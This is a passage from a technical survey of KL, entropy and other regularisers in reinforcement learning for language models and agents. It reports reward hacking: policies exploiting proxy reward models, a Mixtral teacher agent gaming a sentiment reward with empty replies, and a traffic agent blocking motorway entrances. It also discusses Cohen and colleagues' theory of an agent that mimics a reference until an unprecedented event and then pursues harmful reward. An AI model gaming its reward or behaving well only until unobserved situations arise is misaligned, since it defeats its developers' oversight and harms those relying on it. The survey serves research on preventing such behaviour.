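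A small experiment shows why an entropy bonus on actions doesn't prevent a loss of diversity in outcomes. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, then went almost exclusively to the first. A policy trained with inverse scaling kept visiting both. Policy entropy measures variety in routes rather than destinations, so even a policy that chose every route equally often would reach the first destination five times as often as the second.

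### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes DMPO, which adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of responses, DMPO calculates one distribution from their rewards, a Boltzmann distribution, and another from how likely each response is under the model. The added loss is the average squared difference between the two. On hard optimisation problems such as planning short routes, DMPO scored 43.9% for solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Accuracy in mathematics rose by 2 points.

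The paper attributes GRPO's collapse to the mode-seeking reverse KL and presents DMPO as an approximation of the forward KL. The experiments do not test that explanation, because the squared difference is zero at the same point as either KL. A softer target alone could produce the gains.

DMPO's match is also inexact because it measures likelihood by the average log-probability per token, to avoid favouring short responses. If two responses of 100 tokens average −0.5 and −0.6, DMPO rates them as almost equally likely, with odds of 1.1 to 1. But the model is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to produce the first. DMPO can therefore reach a loss of zero while the model almost never samples one of the responses.

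### Conditional KL: protecting only the correct answers

An ordinary KL regulariser penalises the model for becoming more accurate. If accuracy on a prompt rises from 10% to 90%, the KL divergence from the reference is at least 1.76 nats, even if the correct answers keep the same proportions relative to one another. A penalty strong enough to preserve those proportions may therefore also limit accuracy.

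Huang and colleagues separate the two effects with a conditional KL penalty. They compare the policy with the reference only among correct answers, after rescaling each model's probabilities for those answers to add up to one. In the running example, the reference's correct answers have conditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is zero whenever the policy keeps that split, whether its accuracy is 10% or 99%.

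The gradient estimate uses each correct response's log-ratio between policy and reference, minus the average log-ratio of the correct responses in the group. If three correct responses have log-ratios of 2.0, 2.0 and 3.5, the average is 2.5 and the differences are −0.5, −0.5 and 1.0. The penalty lowers the reward of the third response, whose probability has grown the most relative to the reference, and raises the rewards of the first two. It does not apply to wrong responses and has no effect unless the group contains at least two correct ones.

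Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the MATH dataset. A conditional penalty with a weight of 1 preserved about as much entropy among correct answers as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the data, the model with no penalty had the highest pass@k on problems like those in training but collapsed on the hardest of the three test sets. The conditional penalty beat the ordinary one throughout. These results come from one small model, so they are early evidence.

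In the example, conditional KL keeps the correct answers in a 9 to 1 ratio, while MARA makes them equally likely. Conditional KL is the safer choice if the reference policy's preferences are sensible, because it does not promote answers merely for being rare. It cannot help much if the reference policy's correct answers were already nearly all alike.

### When entropy stays constant and the images become alike

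Image generators are an extreme case of a policy that loses diversity without losing entropy. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied flow-matching models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. At each step during reinforcement learning, the model calculates a mean for the next version of the picture and the software adds random noise of a preset strength, so the policy is a normal distribution with a fixed spread.

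The entropy of a normal distribution doesn't depend on its mean, and training changes only the mean, so the policy's entropy stays constant. Yet the pictures for a given prompt became more alike as training progressed. A portrait prompt, for example, produced similar faces, poses and backgrounds.

A model that generates a single number instead of a picture shows how diversity can be lost. It draws a starting number from noise with a standard deviation of 1, calculates a mean from it, and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The results have a standard deviation of about 1 if the mean equals the starting number, but only 0.1 if the mean is always zero. The entropy of the step is the same in both cases because it depends only on the fresh noise, so an entropy bonus would be constant and have no effect on training.

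Tan and colleagues replace this quantity with "perceptual entropy". They decode the noisy picture at each step, pass it through a network that recognises visual content, and measure how far the random noise moved the network's output. Adding this measure to the reward improved the balance between quality and variety in the image generators FLUX.dev and SD3.5-M.

Token entropy in language models can also fail to reflect a loss of distinct solutions, although it at least changes during training. Both cases need a measure of the content that should vary, and the choice of measure determines which differences are protected. In some experiments, Tan and colleagues used the reward model's encoder to save computation. Any visual difference that this encoder does not capture can disappear without lowering perceptual entropy.

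## When does a small KL divergence fail to prevent bad behaviour?

A small KL divergence limits how much more often a policy takes actions that are rare under the reference policy, whether or not they are harmful. It gives little protection against a harmful behaviour that has a small probability under the reference and earns a high reward. The protection is even weaker if the reward contains rare but enormous errors, or if small changes in action add up over many steps.

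### The cost of a rare behaviour

Suppose the reference policy behaves badly in one response out of 1,000. A policy that always behaves badly, but keeps the relative probabilities of the bad responses, has a KL divergence from the reference of log(1/0.001) = 6.9 nats. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.35. If rewards run from 0 to 1, this policy scores higher than the reference, after the penalty, once bad responses earn about 0.35 more reward than ordinary ones. The penalty doesn't depend on how harmful the behaviour is, so it is the same for an odd greeting as for dangerous medical advice if both are equally rare under the reference.

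It costs much less to make a behaviour merely more common. If its probability rises from p to q, the smallest possible divergence is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The table applies this to a behaviour with a reference probability of 0.001.

| New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 2.76 | 0.14 |
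| 100% | 6.91 | 0.35 |

Raising the rate of dangerous advice from 0.1% to 1% of a model's answers would be a serious problem, but it adds very little KL divergence. Making a rarer behaviour equally common requires a larger divergence, but the amount grows only logarithmically with the behaviour's initial rarity. A limit of 10 nats would still allow a policy to show a behaviour in half of its responses when the reference policy shows it in one in a billion.

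Averaging over tokens makes such changes look even smaller. Over a 1,000-token answer, 6.9 nats is about 0.007 nats per token. Nearly all of the divergence may also come from the few tokens where the model commits to the behaviour, after which it can continue as the reference would after the same beginning. A commenter in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and hardly restrains long-term plans. The commenter gives no experimental evidence, but the suggestion is consistent with this arithmetic.

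If the reference policy sometimes produces bad outputs, the optimal policy also produces them some of the time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that making these outputs rarer than they are under the optimal policy would lower the regularised objective.

### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting model. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised language models for the proxy's score. The gold score first rose and then fell.

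They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. By these formulas, all the improvement has disappeared at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to about 6 nats, also predicted the results at 10 nats.

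In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. It left the trained model closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same divergence can correspond to very different amounts of improvement under different methods.

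Later studies found similar patterns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with no KL penalty and with four values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case, with the policy's measured reward rising without a matching gain in quality.

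A limit on divergence can still help if it stops training near the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied where that limit should be. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, D)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and D is the KL divergence. Moving much further than log M therefore adds risk without adding any achievable gain. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the divergence. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted the predicted dependence on M closely, although log M without the square root often fitted almost as well. These experiments selected or reweighted existing responses, so the best limit for reinforcement learning may be different.

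Another approach is to penalise particular bad behaviours, which a KL penalty cannot do because it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) found that, in clinical counselling and creative writing, training on a reward model alone kept raising its score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. In the paper's method, a language model reads responses during training and writes penalties for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to score highly. This allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results.

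### Rewards with heavy tails

The measured reward a policy can gain at a small KL divergence depends on how often the reference policy produces extreme rewards. If the reference's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a policy at a KL divergence of D nats from it can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2D). At 0.02 nats, for example, the gain is at most 0.2 standard deviations.

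Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that there is no such limit when the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the average reward is zero and, for large t, the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy can produce responses with rewards above some threshold more often than the reference does, and otherwise copy the reference.

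| Threshold t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | at least 1 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | at least 10 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | at least 100 | 0.003 |

The theorem states that for any chosen average reward and any positive KL divergence from the reference policy, however small, some policy has both. This holds when rewards under the reference policy are heavy-tailed with a finite average. For language models, the theorem also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text.

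Measured reward is the sum of true quality and error. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality can change only slightly when the KL divergence is tiny, so almost all of the gain in measured reward must come from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This part of the theory does not require error and quality to be independent.

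The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. With heavy-tailed rewards, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to both keep growing, in which case true quality might also improve.

The result is better if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, because the optimal policy's true quality then grows without limit as β falls. For example, suppose both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. At β = 0.5, the target distribution has a KL divergence of 4 nats and raises the average of each by 2, so half of the measured gain is real.

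Kwa and colleagues tested whether reward scores have light or heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 Llama 7B-chat responses looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, though a stronger search might find more extreme scores.

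Gao and colleagues' policies nevertheless got worse with too much optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were not independent. For example, if only mediocre responses have errors in their scores, and these errors are large but average zero, the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. This can happen even when every distribution is light-tailed.

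One objection to the heavy-tailed scenario is that a model would usually have to sample the extreme responses during training before it could learn to favour them. A commenter on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post about the theorem, argued that developers could easily spot such outliers. The reply weakened the post's claim that detection could be "impossible" to "difficult". The remaining concern was that future training methods may be harder to inspect.

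A bounded reward prevents unlimited gains, but it can misrepresent the goal. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a moderately large loss to a huge one. Bounds also don't help with the behaviour in the first table, which needs an advantage of only 0.35.

The forum post proposes a cap on how much more likely any action can become. If no response can become more than ten times as likely as under the reference, a behaviour with a reference probability of 0.1% cannot exceed 1%. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead uses Rényi divergence, which can penalise large increases in probability more strongly than KL does. It proves that limiting this divergence to a fixed value bounds the gain in measured reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

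### When the reference only imitates a trusted policy

A KL penalty rules out anything to which the reference policy gives zero probability. But language models learn to predict what people write, and a good predictor rarely gives anything zero probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a predictor and still behave in ways no trusted person ever would.

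If a trusted person never takes some action and an imitator takes it with probability 0.001, KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. For a policy that always takes the action, KL(policy‖imitator) is 6.9 nats, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves. Each hypothesis is a program, and its starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until an unprecedented event, and then predicts near-optimal reward-seeking. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth of the first one's.

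An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue near-maximal reward, with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats. This is worrying if the reward is flawed and near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour. More training data reduces the problem very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B, without fine-tuning it. The agent played a teacher in a chat of 256 tokens, and Mixtral played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received this score as its reward. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the software limited the agent's total KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats per chat.

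With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then usually gave empty replies too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few empty replies. Later ones added very little KL divergence, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the chat. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only part of the time.

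GPT-3.5-turbo chose the original model's chats over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. When the researchers made the chats longer without raising the limit on total KL divergence, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. They therefore recommend monitoring total KL divergence.

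The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little KL divergence, redirect a predictor into a simple pattern unlike human behaviour. It does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. Silence was also attractive partly because this reward gave half marks for an empty reply. The experiment covered one task and six successful training runs, and the resulting behaviour was rude rather than dangerous. The researchers used a hard limit because they could not tune the usual fixed penalty, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary training.

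The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. Suppose one hypothesis gives three actions probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The pessimistic probabilities are 0.60, 0.29 and 0, which add up to 0.89. The remaining 0.11 is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

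If the true description of the trusted person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore also within that limit of the person. Requests for help become rare over time.

Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they hesitate to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the ensemble might miss an important hypothesis. Staying close to human behaviour could also prevent useful superhuman behaviour. The guarantee of zero probability covers only what the trusted person never does. If the person does something harmful once in 1,000 times, a policy can do it every time with a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats.

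Replacing KL with another measure can make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if total variation is limited instead, only reward-maximising actions become more likely. This is dangerous if the reward is wrong, even when the reference policy imitates the trusted person perfectly.

### Penalising the states a policy visits

Small changes in action probabilities can lead an agent to very different situations. Suppose a reference policy moves left or right with equal probability, and a trained policy moves right 55% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the trained policy is on average 100 places to the right, more than three standard deviations from the reference policy's average position.

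In a simulation of diabetes care in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, so its actions look normal while the patient's glucose level moves far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalises differences between policies' occupancy measures, which are their distributions over the states and actions they visit.

They assume that measured and true reward have a correlation c under the reference policy. Their theorem then gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

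true gain ≥ (1/c) · (measured gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations of the reference's rewards. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of μ/μ_ref − 1 over the trained policy's visits, where μ and μ_ref are the occupancy measures of the trained policy and the reference. If the right-hand side is positive, true reward has improved. The theorem requires that the trained policy visits only what the reference also visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide such a bound in general.

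Chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in probability far more than KL does. Raising a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 1 gives a χ² of 999, compared with a KL of 6.9 nats. In the last row of the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 10 billion and KL is 0.003. A KL penalty on the states visited would still have the heavy-tail problem.

The researchers tested the method in five environments. In the traffic simulation, for example, the measured reward was average speed, and an agent without a penalty blocked the motorway's entrances to let the cars already on it go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

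| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the damage in every environment, but its result was barely different from the reference policy's in the pandemic task and slightly worse in the glucose task. Penalising visits did much better in the glucose task and the gridworld. For the chatbot, each response is a single action, so penalising visits is equivalent to penalising actions, and the comparison there is only between χ² and KL. Their results differed by 0.13, which is less than the variation between the KL runs.

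These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the best penalty weight using the true reward, which a developer would not know. The method also needs a second network to estimate how the agent's state visits differ from the reference policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the original method trained this network too little, so the agent still visited some states that the reference never did. Training it longer reduced those visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng also trained policies for the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which improved worst-case results. Their method requires a value for that correlation, and there is no established way to choose it when the true reward is unknown.

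## How does regularising toward a desired behaviour differ?

Without a reward, an agent with an entropy bonus learns to act at random, and an agent with a penalty toward its starting model returns to that model. If the penalty instead pulls toward a behaviour that someone chose, such as a skilled player's moves, the agent learns that behaviour. An entropy bonus or a penalty toward the starting model only limits how far the reward can move the policy, while a chosen target also moves the policy toward useful behaviour.

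The three cases use the same formula and differ only in the anchor, the policy that the regulariser pulls toward. The table shows how much the anchor matters in the three-action problem with rewards (1.0, 0.9, 0.1), where an expert takes the actions with probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). It gives the optimum for three anchors, all with a weight of 1. In the last column, a fault makes the reward for action 3 appear to be 2.0.

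| Anchor | Optimum without reward | Optimum with reward | Average reward | Probability of action 3 if its reward is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.433, 0.391, 0.176) | 0.803 | 0.588 |
| Starting policy | (0.01, 0.05, 0.94) | (0.023, 0.103, 0.874) | 0.203 | 0.979 |
| Expert | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | (0.837, 0.142, 0.021) | 0.967 | 0.127 |

The expert's policy contains information about the task that the reward does not have to supply. Regularising toward it therefore gives the best result when the reward is right and limits the damage when the reward is wrong, but only if the expert is good.

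The next table adds the previous policy and compares the anchors more generally.

| Anchor | What it knows | Effect on exploration | Lasting bias | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | Nothing | Keeps actions random, without direction | Toward randomness | Probability spreads over useless actions |
| Previous policy | What training has found so far | Slows the loss of variety | None | Gradual collapse |
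| Starting model | What earlier training taught it, good and bad | Favours what the model already does | Toward the model's habits | Rare good behaviour stays rare |
| Chosen behaviour | What someone wants, where examples or a teacher cover it | Leads toward useful actions | Toward the target's level and mistakes | Confident errors outside the examples |

### Expert demonstrations

Demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a detailed reward for it. Researchers can record an expert and fit a policy to the recorded actions, which is called behavioural cloning. A few demonstrations rarely teach the whole task, so the agent then trains with a reward while a KL penalty keeps it near the cloned policy. Ideally, the penalty is strong in situations the expert encountered and weak elsewhere, where the agent has to learn from the reward.

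Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that common cloned policies become more confident away from the demonstrations, where they have no training data. For robot control, a cloned policy usually draws each action from a normal distribution whose mean and variance come from a neural network. Training fits the network closely to the demonstrations but does nothing to keep the variance high elsewhere. In a simulated door-opening task, the variance was small along the expert's paths and fell almost to zero away from them.

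An overconfident anchor makes disagreement very expensive. For two normal distributions, the part of the KL divergence that comes from a difference between their means is

(μ − μ_ref)² / (2σ_ref²)

where μ is a mean and σ_ref is the anchor's standard deviation. A gap of 0.1 between the means costs 0.5 nats if σ_ref is 0.1, and 50 nats if it is 0.01. The gradient that pulls an action back towards the anchor's mean also becomes 100 times as large. The agent then has to copy the cloned policy's guesses in the very places where they are worst, and the huge gradients can make training unstable.

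To check this, Rudner and colleagues took a policy that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. As they lowered the variance, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the trained agent's returns stalled or collapsed.

The anchor's variance needs to grow with distance from the demonstrations, so setting a minimum variance does not solve the problem. Rudner and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its data. They tested it on the door task with 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. Imitation alone, using the anchor's average actions, opened the door about 80% of the time. With a neural network's badly calibrated variance around those same actions, the trained agent did worse than imitation, succeeding at most 20% of the time even though the variance had a floor of about 0.01.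 With the Gaussian process's variance, it succeeded nearly every time.

The Gaussian process is slower with more data. On HalfCheetah, it raised the time for one round of training from 12 seconds to 16 with 1,000 recorded steps, and to 47 with 15,000. The agent did just as well with the smaller set, which came from a single demonstration.

### Human play as a guide to strategy

AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, used human games mainly to explore. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. The agent loses more often if it builds aircraft and uses them badly, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the long sequence of actions needed to build them and use them well. The 20-step chain has the same difficulty, but in StarCraft II human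 players have already found sequences that work.

The researchers trained a network to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning started from this network, and a KL term penalised the agent for diverging from it. They also gave some agents extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. The table shows ratings from a simplified test with one map and one match-up.

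| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty toward the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The KL penalty added 380 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 90% of games against the version without it. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning from a human starting point gained only 84 points over imitation. The continued pull toward human play therefore mattered much more than the starting point in this test. The main reward was for winning, so human-like play was only a means to that end.

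### Human play as the goal

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) wanted play that was both strong and human-like. They call the human policy "desirable in and of itself" for this purpose. Imitation alone was not enough, because networks that copy strong players' moves usually play worse than those players.

For chess and Go, they combined imitation networks with look-ahead search, which approximately maximises expected reward under a forward KL penalty toward the imitation policy. The imitation network alone correctly predicted 53.2% of the moves of chess players rated 1900 to 1999. Adding search raised this to 54.3% with a moderate penalty but lowered it to 52.4% with the weakest penalty. In Go, the corresponding figures were 57.8%, 58.5% and 57.1%. Some settings predicted human moves better than the imitation network and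 also beat it in more than 90% of games. Some planning made the program's play more human as well as stronger because strong human players also plan ahead.

In games that involve cooperation, an agent may also need to play like a human to score well. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of shifting alliances, and in its "no-press" version players can communicate only through their moves. An agent that trains only against copies of itself can settle on conventions that no human shares. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that even unlimited training would not fix this. DORA, an earlier self-taught agent, was superhuman in a two-player version but played poorly with others in the full version.

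Jacob and colleagues' algorithm for such games, piKL, repeatedly simulates a turn and updates each player's policy to

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + β log π_human(a)) / (κ + β) )

Here Q(a) is a move's average simulated score, and κ is a temperature that falls as the simulation continues. Once κ is close to zero, the formula gives the usual target distribution for a KL penalty, with the human policy as the reference.

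Bakhtin and colleagues extended piKL to train an agent called Diplodocus, which uses different weights for itself and for other players. On most turns, it assumes that players' β lies between 0.0001 and 0.1, but it chooses its own move with β = 0.0001. If people play move A 100 times as often as move B, but B's expected score is 0.01 higher, A is still about 90 times as likely as B at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, B is about 220 times as likely as A, and at β = 0.0001, A almost never occurs. Diplodocus can therefore expect human-like moves from others while playing close to its own best reply.

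In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo among 43 regular participants. Their average scores were 27% and 26%, where an equal share would be 14%. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd. BRBot, which had trained to beat a fixed imitation of human play, scored 23%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus beats the best humans, and the tournament alone does not clearly show that it is stronger than BRBot.

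Games against other programs gave clearer results. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and BRBot scored 18%. An agent that started from human imitation but trained without an anchor scored 15%, and its moves became less human during training. All four scores had standard errors of 1 percentage point. As with AlphaStar, starting from human play was a poor substitute for regularising toward it throughout training.

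### Learning from a teacher model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The older approach trains the student on responses the teacher generated. If the student later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in a situation that its training did not cover.

On-policy distillation uses the student's own responses instead. For every token the student writes, it receives the reward

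log π_teacher(token) − log π(token)

On average, this reward equals the negative reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at that point in the text. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the method as a one-line change to software that already has a KL penalty, in which the teacher replaces the reference model. There is no task reward, so the penalty is the whole objective.

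The method gives feedback on every token instead of once per response. In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong approach, while the wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

Qwen's developers report that on-policy distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, so they do not show that distillation can replace reinforcement learning altogether. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 also use the method.

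Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", because a low KL divergence means the teacher would probably behave in the same way. This is reassuring only if the teacher's probabilities are reliable on text the student wrote, and Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found that they can be unreliable there. Cohen and colleagues' experiment with empty replies showed a related weakness, in which a predictor can give high probability to continuing a bad pattern once it has begun. Fu and colleagues improved stability by comparing the two models over several of the teacher's most likely tokens at each point, rather than only on the token the student sampled.

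### Teachers that are too far away

On-policy distillation works best when the student is already close to the teacher. Huang and colleagues explain this through gradient noise. For a whole response y, the method multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by log π_teacher(y) − log π(y). If the models are identical, this multiplier is zero for every response, so the noise vanishes. Supervised training on the teacher's responses is noisy even then, because each batch raises the probability of the particular responses it contains.

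The advantage can reverse when the student's distribution is far from the teacher's. If the student gives a response a probability of 0.5, the multiplier is −13 when the teacher's probability is 10⁻⁶ and −45 when it is 10⁻²⁰. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the variance of the gradient estimate can exceed that of supervised training by an arbitrarily large factor. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) describes the problem as particularly severe when student and teacher come from different model families, because the teacher may assign an extremely low probability to a plausible response. The overconfident cloned policy causes a similar problem in robot control.

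Supervised training can bring the student closer to the teacher before on-policy distillation begins. Thinking Machines Lab first trained its student on 400,000 prompts with written solutions. Supervised training also teaches the student to produce useful tokens that it would otherwise never sample, and so never receive a reward for.

A more capable teacher does not always teach better. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher in the comparison failed to teach its student well. The paper argues that the teacher's token-level rewards need to distinguish the student's correct responses from its incorrect ones, and that the rewards from a capable teacher may not do this if it is very different from the student.

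Moving part of the way towards a better policy can also make a student worse. Suppose a teacher always solves a problem with a difficult method. The student succeeds 60% of the time with a simple method and 10% of the time with the difficult one. If the student switches to the difficult method in 30% of its attempts, its success rate falls to 45%. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) therefore weights the teacher's actions by the student's own advantages. The difficult method has a negative advantage for the student here, so the update would not encourage it until the student got better at it.

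An uncertain teacher can also make training unstable. In a small simulation, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) restricted a student to its ten most likely tokens. When the teacher spread its probability over many tokens, the student's most likely token kept changing and training did not converge.

### Going beyond the teacher

If distillation succeeds completely, the student matches the teacher and has no reason to improve further. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show how to remove this ceiling by rewriting the objective as

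−KL(π‖π_teacher) = E[ log( π_teacher / π_ref ) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

The reference cancels out, so it can be any model that gives every response some probability. Distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at β = 1, and its reward measures how much more likely the teacher makes a response than the reference does. If this reward has a weight of λ, the target becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · ( π_teacher(y) / π_ref(y) )^λ

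At λ = 1, the target is the teacher. Above 1, the target exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference. For example, if the reference gives the right answer 20% of the time and the teacher 60%, the target at λ = 1.25 gives it about 70% of the time.

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn one model into several specialists, then distilled them back into the original model. With λ above 1, the resulting model outperformed each specialist in that specialist's field. But setting λ above 1 also exaggerates the specialists' mistakes. If a specialist had lowered the right answer's probability from 50% to 40%, the distillation target at λ = 1.25 would be about 38%.

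A task reward also lets the policy outperform the anchor, as in Diplodocus. The anchor has no KL penalty, so its regularised score equals its average reward. The optimal policy's regularised score is at least as high even after the penalty is subtracted, so its average reward cannot be lower than the anchor's. This guarantee applies only to the reward used in training, which may be faulty, and only if training reaches the optimum, which it did not for the agents that failed to open the door.

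### Writing the target down

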